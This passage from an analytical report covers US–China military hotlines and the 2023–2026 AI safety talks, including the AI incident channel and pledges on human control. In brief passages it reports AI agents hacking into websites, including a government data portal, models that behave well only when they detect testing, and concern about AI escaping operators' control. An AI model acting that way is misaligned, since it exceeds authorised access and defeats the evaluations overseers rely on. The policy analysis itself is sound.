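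Passey argues that Beijing won the dispute, with an apology and compensation securing the release of the plane and crew after more than four months. His account combines separate events. The crew left after 11 days, once Washington had sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission. The letter did not apologise for the surveillance flight. The aircraft returned in pieces in July. Beijing asked for about $1 million and rejected the $34,567 that Washington eventually offered.

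The next case went better but is little known. In 2009 Chinese fishing vessels harassed the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Paul Haenle, then on the National Security Council staff, recalls that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. In *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021), he uses the case to argue that critics count only the failures, because incidents that officers resolve quietly stay out of the news. He is defending a policy he took part in, but his point about the evidence is sound.

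In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines. The ship's crew acknowledged radio requests to return it, then ignored them. China gave the drone back within a week, after American protests. Neither side seems to have used the defence telephone link, so we can learn little from the episode about whether anyone would have answered.

The clearest success came in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, used the defence telephone link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not start a conflict with China before the election. Milley knew what to say partly because the Pentagon had learned of Beijing's fears through unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts and retired officers.

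American officials cite the last two cases most often. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Contact between the leaders was working, as Biden and Xi had spoken by telephone five days earlier, but Biden could not order the Speaker to stay at home. China answered the visit with large military exercises around the island. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, and Milley both tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed.

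This escalation was hardly inadvertent, since each government knew what the other was going to do and thought itself entitled to respond. American officials told Freeman and McFarland that it was like watching two trains on a collision path. A call could still have helped if a missile had gone astray during the exercises, but it could not have removed the cause of the escalation.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defence telephone link, and Wei refused. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials thought the two sides had set up the link for this sort of event. But Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, had spoken to the US Secretary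 of State, Antony Blinken, the day before, and the balloon had already been shot down when Austin called. From Beijing's point of view, a call offered little beyond an American justification for shooting it down.

Freeman and McFarland contrast the balloon with Milley's call. In 2020 Chinese leaders thought an American attack might be coming and wanted to hear that it was not, while in 2023 they expected no attack. If this reading is right, Chinese officials answer when they are afraid, which is when an answer matters most. That is encouraging, but it is based on only two calls. The embassy bombing is evidence against it, since Jiang had some reason to be alarmed and still would not speak to Clinton.

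Chinese officials refused or delayed contact in four of the seven cases and talked in two, and in 2016 nobody appears to have called. Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if officers had quietly settled other incidents. Three or four more settlements like the one in 2009 would be enough for successes to outnumber refusals and delays.

The calls in these cases also came from the American side. They show how Beijing responds when Washington wants to talk, but not how quickly Beijing would call if its own forces made a dangerous mistake. If a Chinese AI system malfunctioned, how quickly Beijing called would matter more for the AI incident channel than how it responds to American calls.

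### The break of August 2022 and the return of contact

On 5 August 2022 Beijing cancelled calls between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks, and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes this as a suspension of the hotline, but the defence telephone link was not on Beijing's list. The line stayed connected, though the Chinese side refused to take a call in February 2023.

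Austin still met Wei in Cambodia that November, three months after the cancellations. But in June 2023 Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin at a security conference in Singapore. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted. That weekend a Chinese destroyer crossed the path of an American one in the Taiwan Strait, passing about 150 yards from it. In its annual report on the Chinese military that autumn, the Pentagon said that Beijing had "denied, canceled or ignored" communications and meetings for much of 2022 and 2023, according to the Macau Daily Times.

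Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contact when they met in California on 15 November 2023, 15 months after the cancellations. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, counted this among the welcome results of a summit for which expectations had been modest. The arrangements then came back one at a time:

| Contact | When it resumed | Time since the cancellations of August 2022 |
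|---|---|---|
| Call between the two top military officers | December 2023 | 16 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Maritime safety talks | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Call between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

The commanders' calls were the last contact to resume, although they were the most likely to matter in an incident at sea. Austin met Dong Jun, Li's successor as defence minister, in Singapore in May 2024. Teng and Abbugao (2024) reported that they talked for more than an hour and that Austin expected the commanders' calls to resume "in the coming months", which they did in September.

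Some military contact had lapsed before Pelosi's visit. The policy talks had last been held in September 2021, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, 11 months before Beijing cancelled them. Austin had already tried three times in 2021 to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Chinese media said he should have asked for the defence minister instead.

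Chinese refusals explain only part of the decline, because Washington also let contacts lapse. Haenle counts 41 military exchanges in 2014 and fewer than 20 a year during Trump's first term, and notes that the administration abandoned a high-level security dialogue in 2019. Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) cites an estimate by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that most of the more than 90 channels between the two governments went dormant during that term.

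### Did pilots behave differently?

If the channels affect conduct, dangerous encounters should have become rarer after contact resumed. In October 2023, before it resumed, the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 coercive and risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, or about one every four days. That was more than in the previous decade. The count was nearly 300 when it included the aircraft of allies and partners.

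Intercepts are routine. Fighters fly out to identify a foreign aircraft and follow it at a distance. The Pentagon's figure covers only intercepts it judged dangerous or intimidating, for example because a fighter came very close or released flares in front of the other aircraft. Beijing disputes the label. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, told the South China Morning Post that China regards the manoeuvres as necessary for its security. He agreed that nobody wants a collision, but said the Americans should stay away or fly less often.

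The Pentagon does not appear to have published a total for the two years after November 2023 to compare with the earlier 180. American officials did say in 2024 that dangerous intercepts of American aircraft had become less common, which is useful but less precise evidence.

Even a large, well-documented fall would leave the cause uncertain. The Pentagon's two-year period began in autumn 2021, before Beijing had cancelled anything, so Chinese pilots had become more aggressive for some other reason. Al Jazeera correctly reports that a series of close encounters followed the 2022 break, but another series preceded it.

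Xi's own decisions may also explain the fall in intercepts. If he wanted better relations before a summit, he might have told his air force to be careful and his defence ministry to resume talks. Intercepts would then have fallen as the channels reopened, though neither change caused the other. Fewer American flights could also lower the count. If the United States had taken Zhou's advice and flown half as often, the count might have halved even if Chinese pilots flew as before. Separating these explanations would require the monthly number of dangerous intercepts per flight before and after both August 2022 and November 2023.

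The maritime talks at least deal directly with the problem. Sim's *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks* reports that after the restoration, officers met in Hawaii and then in the Chinese port of Qingdao, where they compared safety practices and tried to "clarify intent". An officer who flew or commanded in a disputed encounter can explain there what he thought the other crew was doing, which could plausibly make the next encounter safer. Neither military has published enough about the meetings for outsiders to check whether they have had this effect.

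### What Beijing asked for and what it got

China's habit of suspending military contact began before the hotlines existed. Haenle notes that it did so during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. The table lists the main breaks since 1998, including partial ones. Their lengths are approximate because contacts usually resumed in stages.

| Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | What Beijing asked for | What it got |
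|---|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | The leaders' call, for several days; military contacts, for about eight months | An apology, an inquiry, punishment of those responsible and compensation | Apologies, an explanation that it rejected, and $32.5 million |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Official replies, for 12 hours; many military contacts until late 2002, partly because Washington restricted them | An apology, compensation and an end to surveillance flights | A letter of regret; the flights continued |
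| US arms sale to Taiwan, October 2008 | Many military exchanges, for about five months | Cancellation of the sale | The sale went ahead |
| US arms sale to Taiwan, January 2010 | Many military exchanges, for about eight months | Cancellation of the sale | The sale went ahead |
| US sanctions over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons, September 2018 | Staff talks and a visit by the navy chief; the defence ministers met again within a month | Withdrawal of the sanctions | The sanctions stayed |
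| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Commanders' calls, policy talks and maritime talks; 15 months until the agreement to resume, 25 until the last of them did | Respect for its position on Taiwan and, later, an end to the sanctions on Li | A summit, but no announced change on either point; Li lost his post in October 2023 |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, November 2024 | A meeting of defence ministers; about ten months until the next call between ministers, across a change of US administration | An end to the sales | No announced change |
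| No announced trigger, from autumn 2024 | Talks between regional commanders, for two years | No public demand | Not known |

Beijing received money or a statement of regret only in the two cases in which Chinese citizens had died. Suspending contact over arms sales, sanctions and Pelosi's visit won no announced concession, and Beijing resumed contact anyway. Its aims are harder to establish. It may have suspended contact as a protest for a domestic audience, or to make Washington hesitate before the next arms sale. Any sales prevented this way would not appear in a table of past events.

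Some agreements survived disputes in other areas. In May 2014 Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the PLA, and China left a joint working group on cybersecurity, but the two militaries still concluded their memoranda on notification and encounters that year. Dong's refusal to meet Austin in November 2024 was the first breakdown in the ministers' talks in a year, according to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, but it did not end the maritime talks. Beijing seems to have become more selective about cutting off contact since 2022, when it cancelled three arrangements at once, although two years is a short time to see a trend.

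### From the Hegseth–Dong agreement to December 2026

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, then met Dong in Malaysia and announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate any problems", according to Samaa TV. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual and expected it to have no practical effect.

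The two countries have met more than pessimists expected. US and Chinese officers held maritime safety talks in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, which Dang (2026) described as the first military contact since the presidents' summit in Beijing. On 23 July, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, received Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, according to Robson (2026). Ma is a diplomat and commands no forces, so the visit did little to connect the two militaries.

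The commanders' meeting was more significant. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin, head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, in Victoria, Canada. The meeting was their first in person and ended a two-year gap in talks at their level. The conference they were attending ran from 31 August to 2 September, according to The Tribune's *US PACOM commander advances regional security ties*, which would explain why UA.News dates the meeting to August and other reports date it to September.

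According to the American account, they discussed open lines of communication, the risk of miscalculation, and safe conduct between their forces. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry mentioned only that its delegation had held bilateral meetings, including one with the Americans. Neither side announced a direct line between the two commanders. Yang's forces would carry out any Chinese operation against Taiwan, so he is probably the officer Paparo would most need to reach.

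The Crisis Communications Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News calls it the group's first meeting, but Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays a Pentagon statement, calls it annual. China's defence ministry said it was the fourth, according to *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

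The 2026 session was certainly not the first, since the group had met in October 2020. The other two descriptions can both be right. In 2024 Austin welcomed a plan to convene such a group by the end of the year. If it met then and again in 2025, the 2026 session would be the fourth in all and the third in a row. If the group had met every year since 2020, the 2026 session would be its seventh.

The officials at the meeting were fairly junior. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy director of a bureau in the PLA's office for international cooperation. They discussed "additional channels" and quicker ways to communicate. A year after Hegseth announced new channels, the two sides were still discussing which ones to create.

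Two weeks later, from 18 to 20 November, officers met in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime agreement. They reviewed how both sides had followed the encounter rules that year and agreed on topics for 2027. Neither government cancelled the talks, which overlapped with the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen and the start of the new American chip rule.

### The unsigned memorandum

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China announced that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026), also attributes the promise to Beijing's account of the summit. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarizing an SCMP article, says that China proposed the idea, but other summaries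 of that article say only that China was the first to mention it.

As far as public reports show, the two sides had not signed the memorandum by 3 December, two weeks after the Shenzhen summit. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that day that the two militaries were still working to finalise it. According to NDTV, China's account of the summit included an action plan for strategic stability and cooperation on AI and drug control, but no memorandum. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not yet published its own account.

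Washington usually asks and Beijing usually stalls, but this delay seems to come mainly from the American side. Three unnamed sources told the SCMP that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department differed over what the memorandum should cover, according to a summary on UDN. One said that Beijing seemed keen to conclude it, while American officials disagreed about how far to take cooperation. Anonymous sources may have their own reasons for blaming a particular department, and Beijing can look eager at little risk while Washington is divided. Still, the case is evidence against assuming that the usual pattern always holds.

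More visits may provide an occasion to sign. Stephen Orlins, then president of the National Committee on US–China Relations, said in November that Hegseth and Paparo might soon travel to China. Paparo would be the first American commander in his post to visit since 2015.

The scope of the memorandum probably matters more than its date. A Chinese analyst quoted in the SCMP report said that the existing groups are too junior for a major crisis and can handle only tactical events, such as an accidental clash or a close encounter between ships. They were not built for a nuclear alert or a confrontation over Taiwan. Another of the newspaper's sources said that the two countries still had no institutionalised top-level crisis management system, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. A memorandum confined to close encounters would mostly repeat the 2014 rules. A memorandum that named senior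 officials on each side and required them to acknowledge messages within a fixed time would address the failures of 1999, 2001 and 2023.

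## The AI negotiations from 2023 to December 2026

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made AI risk a subject of talks between their governments. Over the next three years, officials held two publicly known rounds, in Geneva in 2024 and in New York in 2026. The presidents conducted the rest of the negotiations at summits. Neither government has published much about any of these meetings.

### From Woodside to Lima

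Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed only that officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Days earlier the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that they would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones and from the control of nuclear warheads, but they made no such pledge. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals.

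A month before the Woodside summit, Beijing set out its wider aims in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative called for AI to remain under human control and objected to countries using their dominance in a technology to cut others off from the AI supply chain. That objection was plainly aimed at Washington, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

The Biden administration sent a large delegation to the Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024, and it wanted to discuss AI systems that escape their operators' control. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed this worry as academic and soon turned to American export controls. The newspaper quotes only one participant by name, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department, so the account may come only from the American side. But the Chinese foreign ministry's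 summary of the meeting supports the account, because it included a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The American summary included a complaint about Chinese misuse of the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second round.

American officials disagree about why the Chinese delegates reacted this way. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks they did not share the American belief in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and that losing control of such a system seemed abstract to them. He also thinks Beijing suspects a trap in any American proposal to limit a technology. Remler doubts that Chinese officials were so detached. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it has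 chosen a different goal.

If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials should become more interested in safety as AI systems become more dangerous. In Remler's account, they already understood the danger in 2024 and talked about chips because they wanted chips. In that case, more dangerous systems alone would not change what the officials ask for.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the published words. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise, and American officials had publicly urged China to follow. Beijing probably gave up very little, since it is hard to imagine the Communist Party's leaders giving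 that decision to a machine or to anyone else. Still, the two governments had agreed on a sentence about AI and weapons six months after Geneva, and Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal".

### The lapse of 2025 and the alarm over Mythos

Biden left office two months later. Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they took a more laissez-faire view of AI and showed little interest. He has a reason to present his successors as careless, but no AI round took place in 2025, which fits his account. Beijing kept talking about AI in other settings. It proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai that July, and Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October. Washington seems to have let this guardrail lapse, as it did several military contacts during Trump's first term.

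The American attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after the American AI company Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos and withheld it from general release. People in government and industry saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line before Trump travelled to Beijing in May.

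Alarm in Washington is easier to document than alarm in Beijing. Remler says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", but he describes despair at ever catching up, not fear of losing control of AI. Beijing might want a channel for either reason. If American companies are building systems that China can't match, a line to Washington offers some chance of an early warning when one of those systems goes wrong.

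The United States may also have had motives besides fear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve such discussions. Even after Mythos, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers.

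Before the Beijing summit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" about an AI channel, whose form was "yet to be determined". The presidents created a Board of Trade at the summit, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). They do not seem to have settled the AI channel there, since the two governments did not announce an agreement to establish one until September.

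### New York and Washington, September 2026

Beijing disclosed little before the September talks. Asked on 7 September about reports that AI talks were weeks away, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to 邵 and 冯's Xinhua report, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (2026). Ten days later Bessent said he was willing to discuss the AI risks both countries face, while his government was rejecting calls from within the industry to slow AI development and stressing its race with China, according to Sina's *美财长贝森特：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), which relays an interview with the American news site Axios.

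Bessent and He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, joined by Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. The Straits Times' *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the officials expected to talk all day about trade and AI. Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing".

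The official descriptions of the day contain almost no detail. Bessent called it "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Chinese officials used the same three adjectives for a video call on 6 November and for farm talks later that month. UDN gives slightly more detail, reporting that the teams discussed the risks and public benefits of AI, agreed to set up a dedicated channel for major AI emergencies, and planned another round before the end of the year.

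Both sides sent officials with far more authority in 2026 than they had sent to Geneva in 2024. In Geneva, a department head from the Chinese foreign ministry faced officials from the State Department and the National Security Council. In 2026, a vice-premier faced a member of the American cabinet. But both men also run the trade negotiations. The Chinese delegates in Geneva had to bring export controls into a meeting about AI safety. By the New York talks, AI safety had become one item in a trade negotiation, where delegates could complain about chips at any time.

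Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, American officials announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and Beijing did not immediately comment, according to the Manila Times report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day. It included the channel, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a next round in November.

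Both governments had now announced the same things, for the first time on AI since Lima. But they used different names for the subject. The White House wrote "SI" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI". They also wanted different things from the dialogue. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, said on 28 September that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. He presented the talks with Washington as part of building a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua. Beijing, then, gains from holding the dialogue at all, because it shows the United States treating China as an equal. The United States gains only if the line works and brings it a warning about a dangerous system.

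### What Bessent wanted the talks to exchange

Bessent, Greer and He spoke again by video on 6 November. The Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent American trade restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) contains nothing about AI.

Four days later, Bessent described what he expected from the AI talks at the National Committee on US–China Relations dinner in New York. Besides the warning channel, he wanted the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

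The testing proposal is the most concrete idea in the public record of the 2026 talks. Before a company releases a model, testers try to make it do harmful things, such as breaking into a practice network, and count how often it succeeds. If American testers discovered that a model behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested, they could describe how they found this out. Chinese testers could then look for the same fault in Chinese models, and neither country would have to hand over a model or a test result. But a thorough test of hacking skill is also useful for training a model to hack better, so each side would have to decide which methods are safe to share.

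Two weeks later, Abiri (2026) made a similar proposal in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese financial magazine Caixin. Abiri argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This goes further than Bessent's idea of comparing tests, which would not require any company to run them.

At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in trade, technology and other fields, and for careful management of differences, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that he discussed the testing proposal or the channel.

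By then a real case had made the channel's purpose clearer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, cited the case to point out how hard it is to prove that such an intrusion was not deliberate, but still called a hotline "a step in the right direction". In the same article, Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the hotline. Neither government had publicly answered him by early December.

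### The dispute over Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described their agreement on military AI to CNBC the next day. He put it in three ways, as The Straits Times quotes him, and they do not mean the same thing:

- People should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
- No major military operation should begin without a person being involved.

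Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because the crew would have no time to decide. The first version would seem to forbid that, and the other two would allow it. If a general approves a bombing campaign and software then picks each target, the third version would allow it, since a person was involved at the start, but the second might not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from 30 November, raises the same question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. As Udinmwen writes, the governments would also have to decide which operations count as major.

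Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's words alongside the Chinese account, in which Xi asks only for human control of AI in general. Xi had already spoken of human control during his September visit, and Beijing's own initiative had used the phrase in October 2023. The Chinese account is therefore compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it, since Xi would probably have said the same thing even if nobody in Shenzhen had mentioned weapons.

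Trump's public remarks that week do not settle the matter. In his speech at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not permit it, according to VOA. But he told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI and that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may see no conflict if he objects to international rules but not national ones. As reported, he did not mention a pledge about weapons in either remark.

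The two accounts could differ for several reasons. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's rule in private and his officials left it out of the Chinese readout. Trump may have proposed it, and Xi may have replied in general terms that Bessent took for assent. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's usual phrase into something more specific. Bessent had travelled to Asia with Trump and leads on the AI talks, so he was well placed to know what the presidents said. He also had reason to present the trip as a success, and he counted the agreement among its major achievements. Later in the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

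The Lima precedent makes the private-agreement explanation less convincing, because in 2024 both governments published the nuclear commitment even though it concerned their most secret decisions. On 25 November, six days after the Shenzhen meeting, China and the Netherlands also published a joint statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to UDN. That statement contains no limit on weapons either, but it shows that Chinese officials were willing to discuss military AI publicly that month, at least in a form that gives the United Nations a role.

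On this evidence, both presidents probably endorsed human control of AI as a principle. Only American accounts support the rule Bessent described for military operations, and nobody has produced a text, though he might still be right. A joint statement in Miami, or a Chinese spokesperson repeating his words, would settle the question.

### The round promised for November

The two governments had promised a new round of the AI Dialogue in November, but by 4 December there was no public sign that it had taken place. UDN gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams were already working through the agenda, participants and topics, but no other outlet seems to have carried that date. It was the day after Thanksgiving, which would be an odd choice for an American delegation.

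Chinese ministries usually announce such meetings quickly. Xinhua reported the New York talks within a day. When the farm group of the Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the commerce ministry published an account on the 25th, according to Anews. After a week, neither government has said that the AI round took place, which suggests that they postponed it, though they may have met quietly at a lower level.

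Washington could also claim, though weakly, that the round happened in Shenzhen. The White House had promised a "high-level exchange" by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), and Bessent said beforehand that the American side would make superintelligence a main subject of its consultations there. But Caixin published Abiri's article five days after the presidents met, with a caption that still described the next dialogue as due in November.

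Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Neither government has announced an AI item for that meeting, and the presidents will have other subjects to discuss, including the expiring trade truce. In late November media reported that Washington was planning new tariffs on China and other trading partners, and Guo Jiakun responded that nobody gains from a trade war, according to Africanews (2026). Still, if the incident channel is working, the presidents' meeting is the obvious place to announce it.

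### Steady accumulation or the same promise again

The two governments may be making slow progress. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told ABC News in September that the emphasis on crisis mechanisms and regular meetings between officials looked like an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. A more sceptical interpretation is that the governments keep giving new names to the same modest promise to talk. Separating what they have committed to from what they have announced helps to show which interpretation is right.

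| Commitment | Who has published it | What was new | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023: officials will discuss AI risk | Both governments | The first agreement to hold such talks | One round in May 2024, then none for 28 months |
| Lima, 2024: people control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | The first joint sentence on AI and weapons | Neither government has withdrawn it |
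| Washington, 2026: an AI Dialogue | Both governments | More senior officials, from the trade side; otherwise it renews the Woodside promise | The November round is unconfirmed |
| Washington, 2026: an AI incident channel | Both governments | The first agreement to build one, though the idea dates from 2023 | Bessent said in November that the two sides were setting it up |
| Shenzhen, 2026: no major military operation without a person involved | Neither; Bessent described it on television | It would extend the Lima principle to conventional war | No text and no Chinese confirmation |

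The sceptics are right about the AI Dialogue. Both governments called the Geneva meeting the first round of their intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but two years later Global Times and UDN also described the New York talks as the first. The channel has also produced more news than substance. An American official spoke of wanting one in May, officials announced it before the September summit, the White House and Xinhua announced it afterwards, and Bessent said in November that work on it was under way. Each report could be read as a new step, although the two governments had agreed to the channel only once.

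The order of events better supports the hopeful reading. The South China Morning Post expected a pledge at Woodside covering both nuclear control and autonomous weapons. The presidents made the nuclear pledge a year later. If Bessent is right about Shenzhen, the two countries have now reached a looser version of the pledge on autonomous weapons. The idea of a channel also lasted through a change of American president and a year in which Washington ignored it, which suggests that it serves some interest on both sides.

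The published record therefore suggests slow progress up to September 2026. Claims of progress since then rest on one American official's account or on unconfirmed meetings. Two months is a short time to judge, since the defence telephone link took years to agree. Technicians tested the Moscow hotline, however, about ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed the agreement, which included an annex listing the cables and teletype machines. By 4 December 2026, ten weeks after the Washington summit ended on 25 September, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced a test of the AI channel or named the officials who would answer it.

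## What the agreed texts require and leave out

Since the Woodside summit, Washington and Beijing have published about five sentences of shared commitments on AI. These require them to talk, build a communication channel and keep people in charge of one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. None defines its terms or gives either government a way to check the other's compliance, so their effect depends largely on how each side interprets a few ordinary words.

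### The wording side by side

Besides its sentence on nuclear weapons, the Lima statement of November 2024 has one on military AI. In it, the presidents stressed the need to weigh the technology's potential risks and develop it prudently and responsibly, according to Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak report that translates the White House text. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, from Vietnam, reports that the Chinese summary repeated the position.

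For the September 2026 commitments, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. They issued no shared text in Shenzhen, so the table compares Bessent's television remarks with Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Italics mark the words that neither government has defined.

| Commitment | American wording | Chinese wording |
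|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | "the need to maintain *human control* over the *decision to use* nuclear weapons" | The same commitment |
| AI Dialogue, September 2026 | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI"; next *exchange* "by November 2026" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI"; next *exchange* "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel for SI *incidents*" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI *incidents*" |
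| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "always be *involved* in any *military decisions* that SI makes"; no autonomy for "*major military actions*" | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under *human control*" |

The September versions match almost word for word, but neither government has explained what counts as an exchange or who has to attend one. Washington could therefore claim that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen counted as one, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) predicted.

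The term "incident" leaves a bigger gap. In September Xi spoke of guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", which describes people doing deliberate harm. Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving either country's models, which could include unintended harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The case of the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government site on its own would count as an accident, which Xi's phrase does not obviously cover.

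In Xinhua's Shenzhen account, Xi said the two countries should ensure human control, but the only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for their relationship. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Trump calls for cooperation on "superintelligence" while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence", so Chinese officials were willing to report the American term without adopting it.

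The September promises also leave a gap between the AI channel and the planned military memorandum on crisis communication. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the channel as part of item seven and mentions the memorandum in a separate paragraph after the numbered list, without connecting the two. If a malfunctioning military drone crossed into the other side's airspace, officials could argue that it fell under either arrangement, or neither.

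### Three meanings of human control

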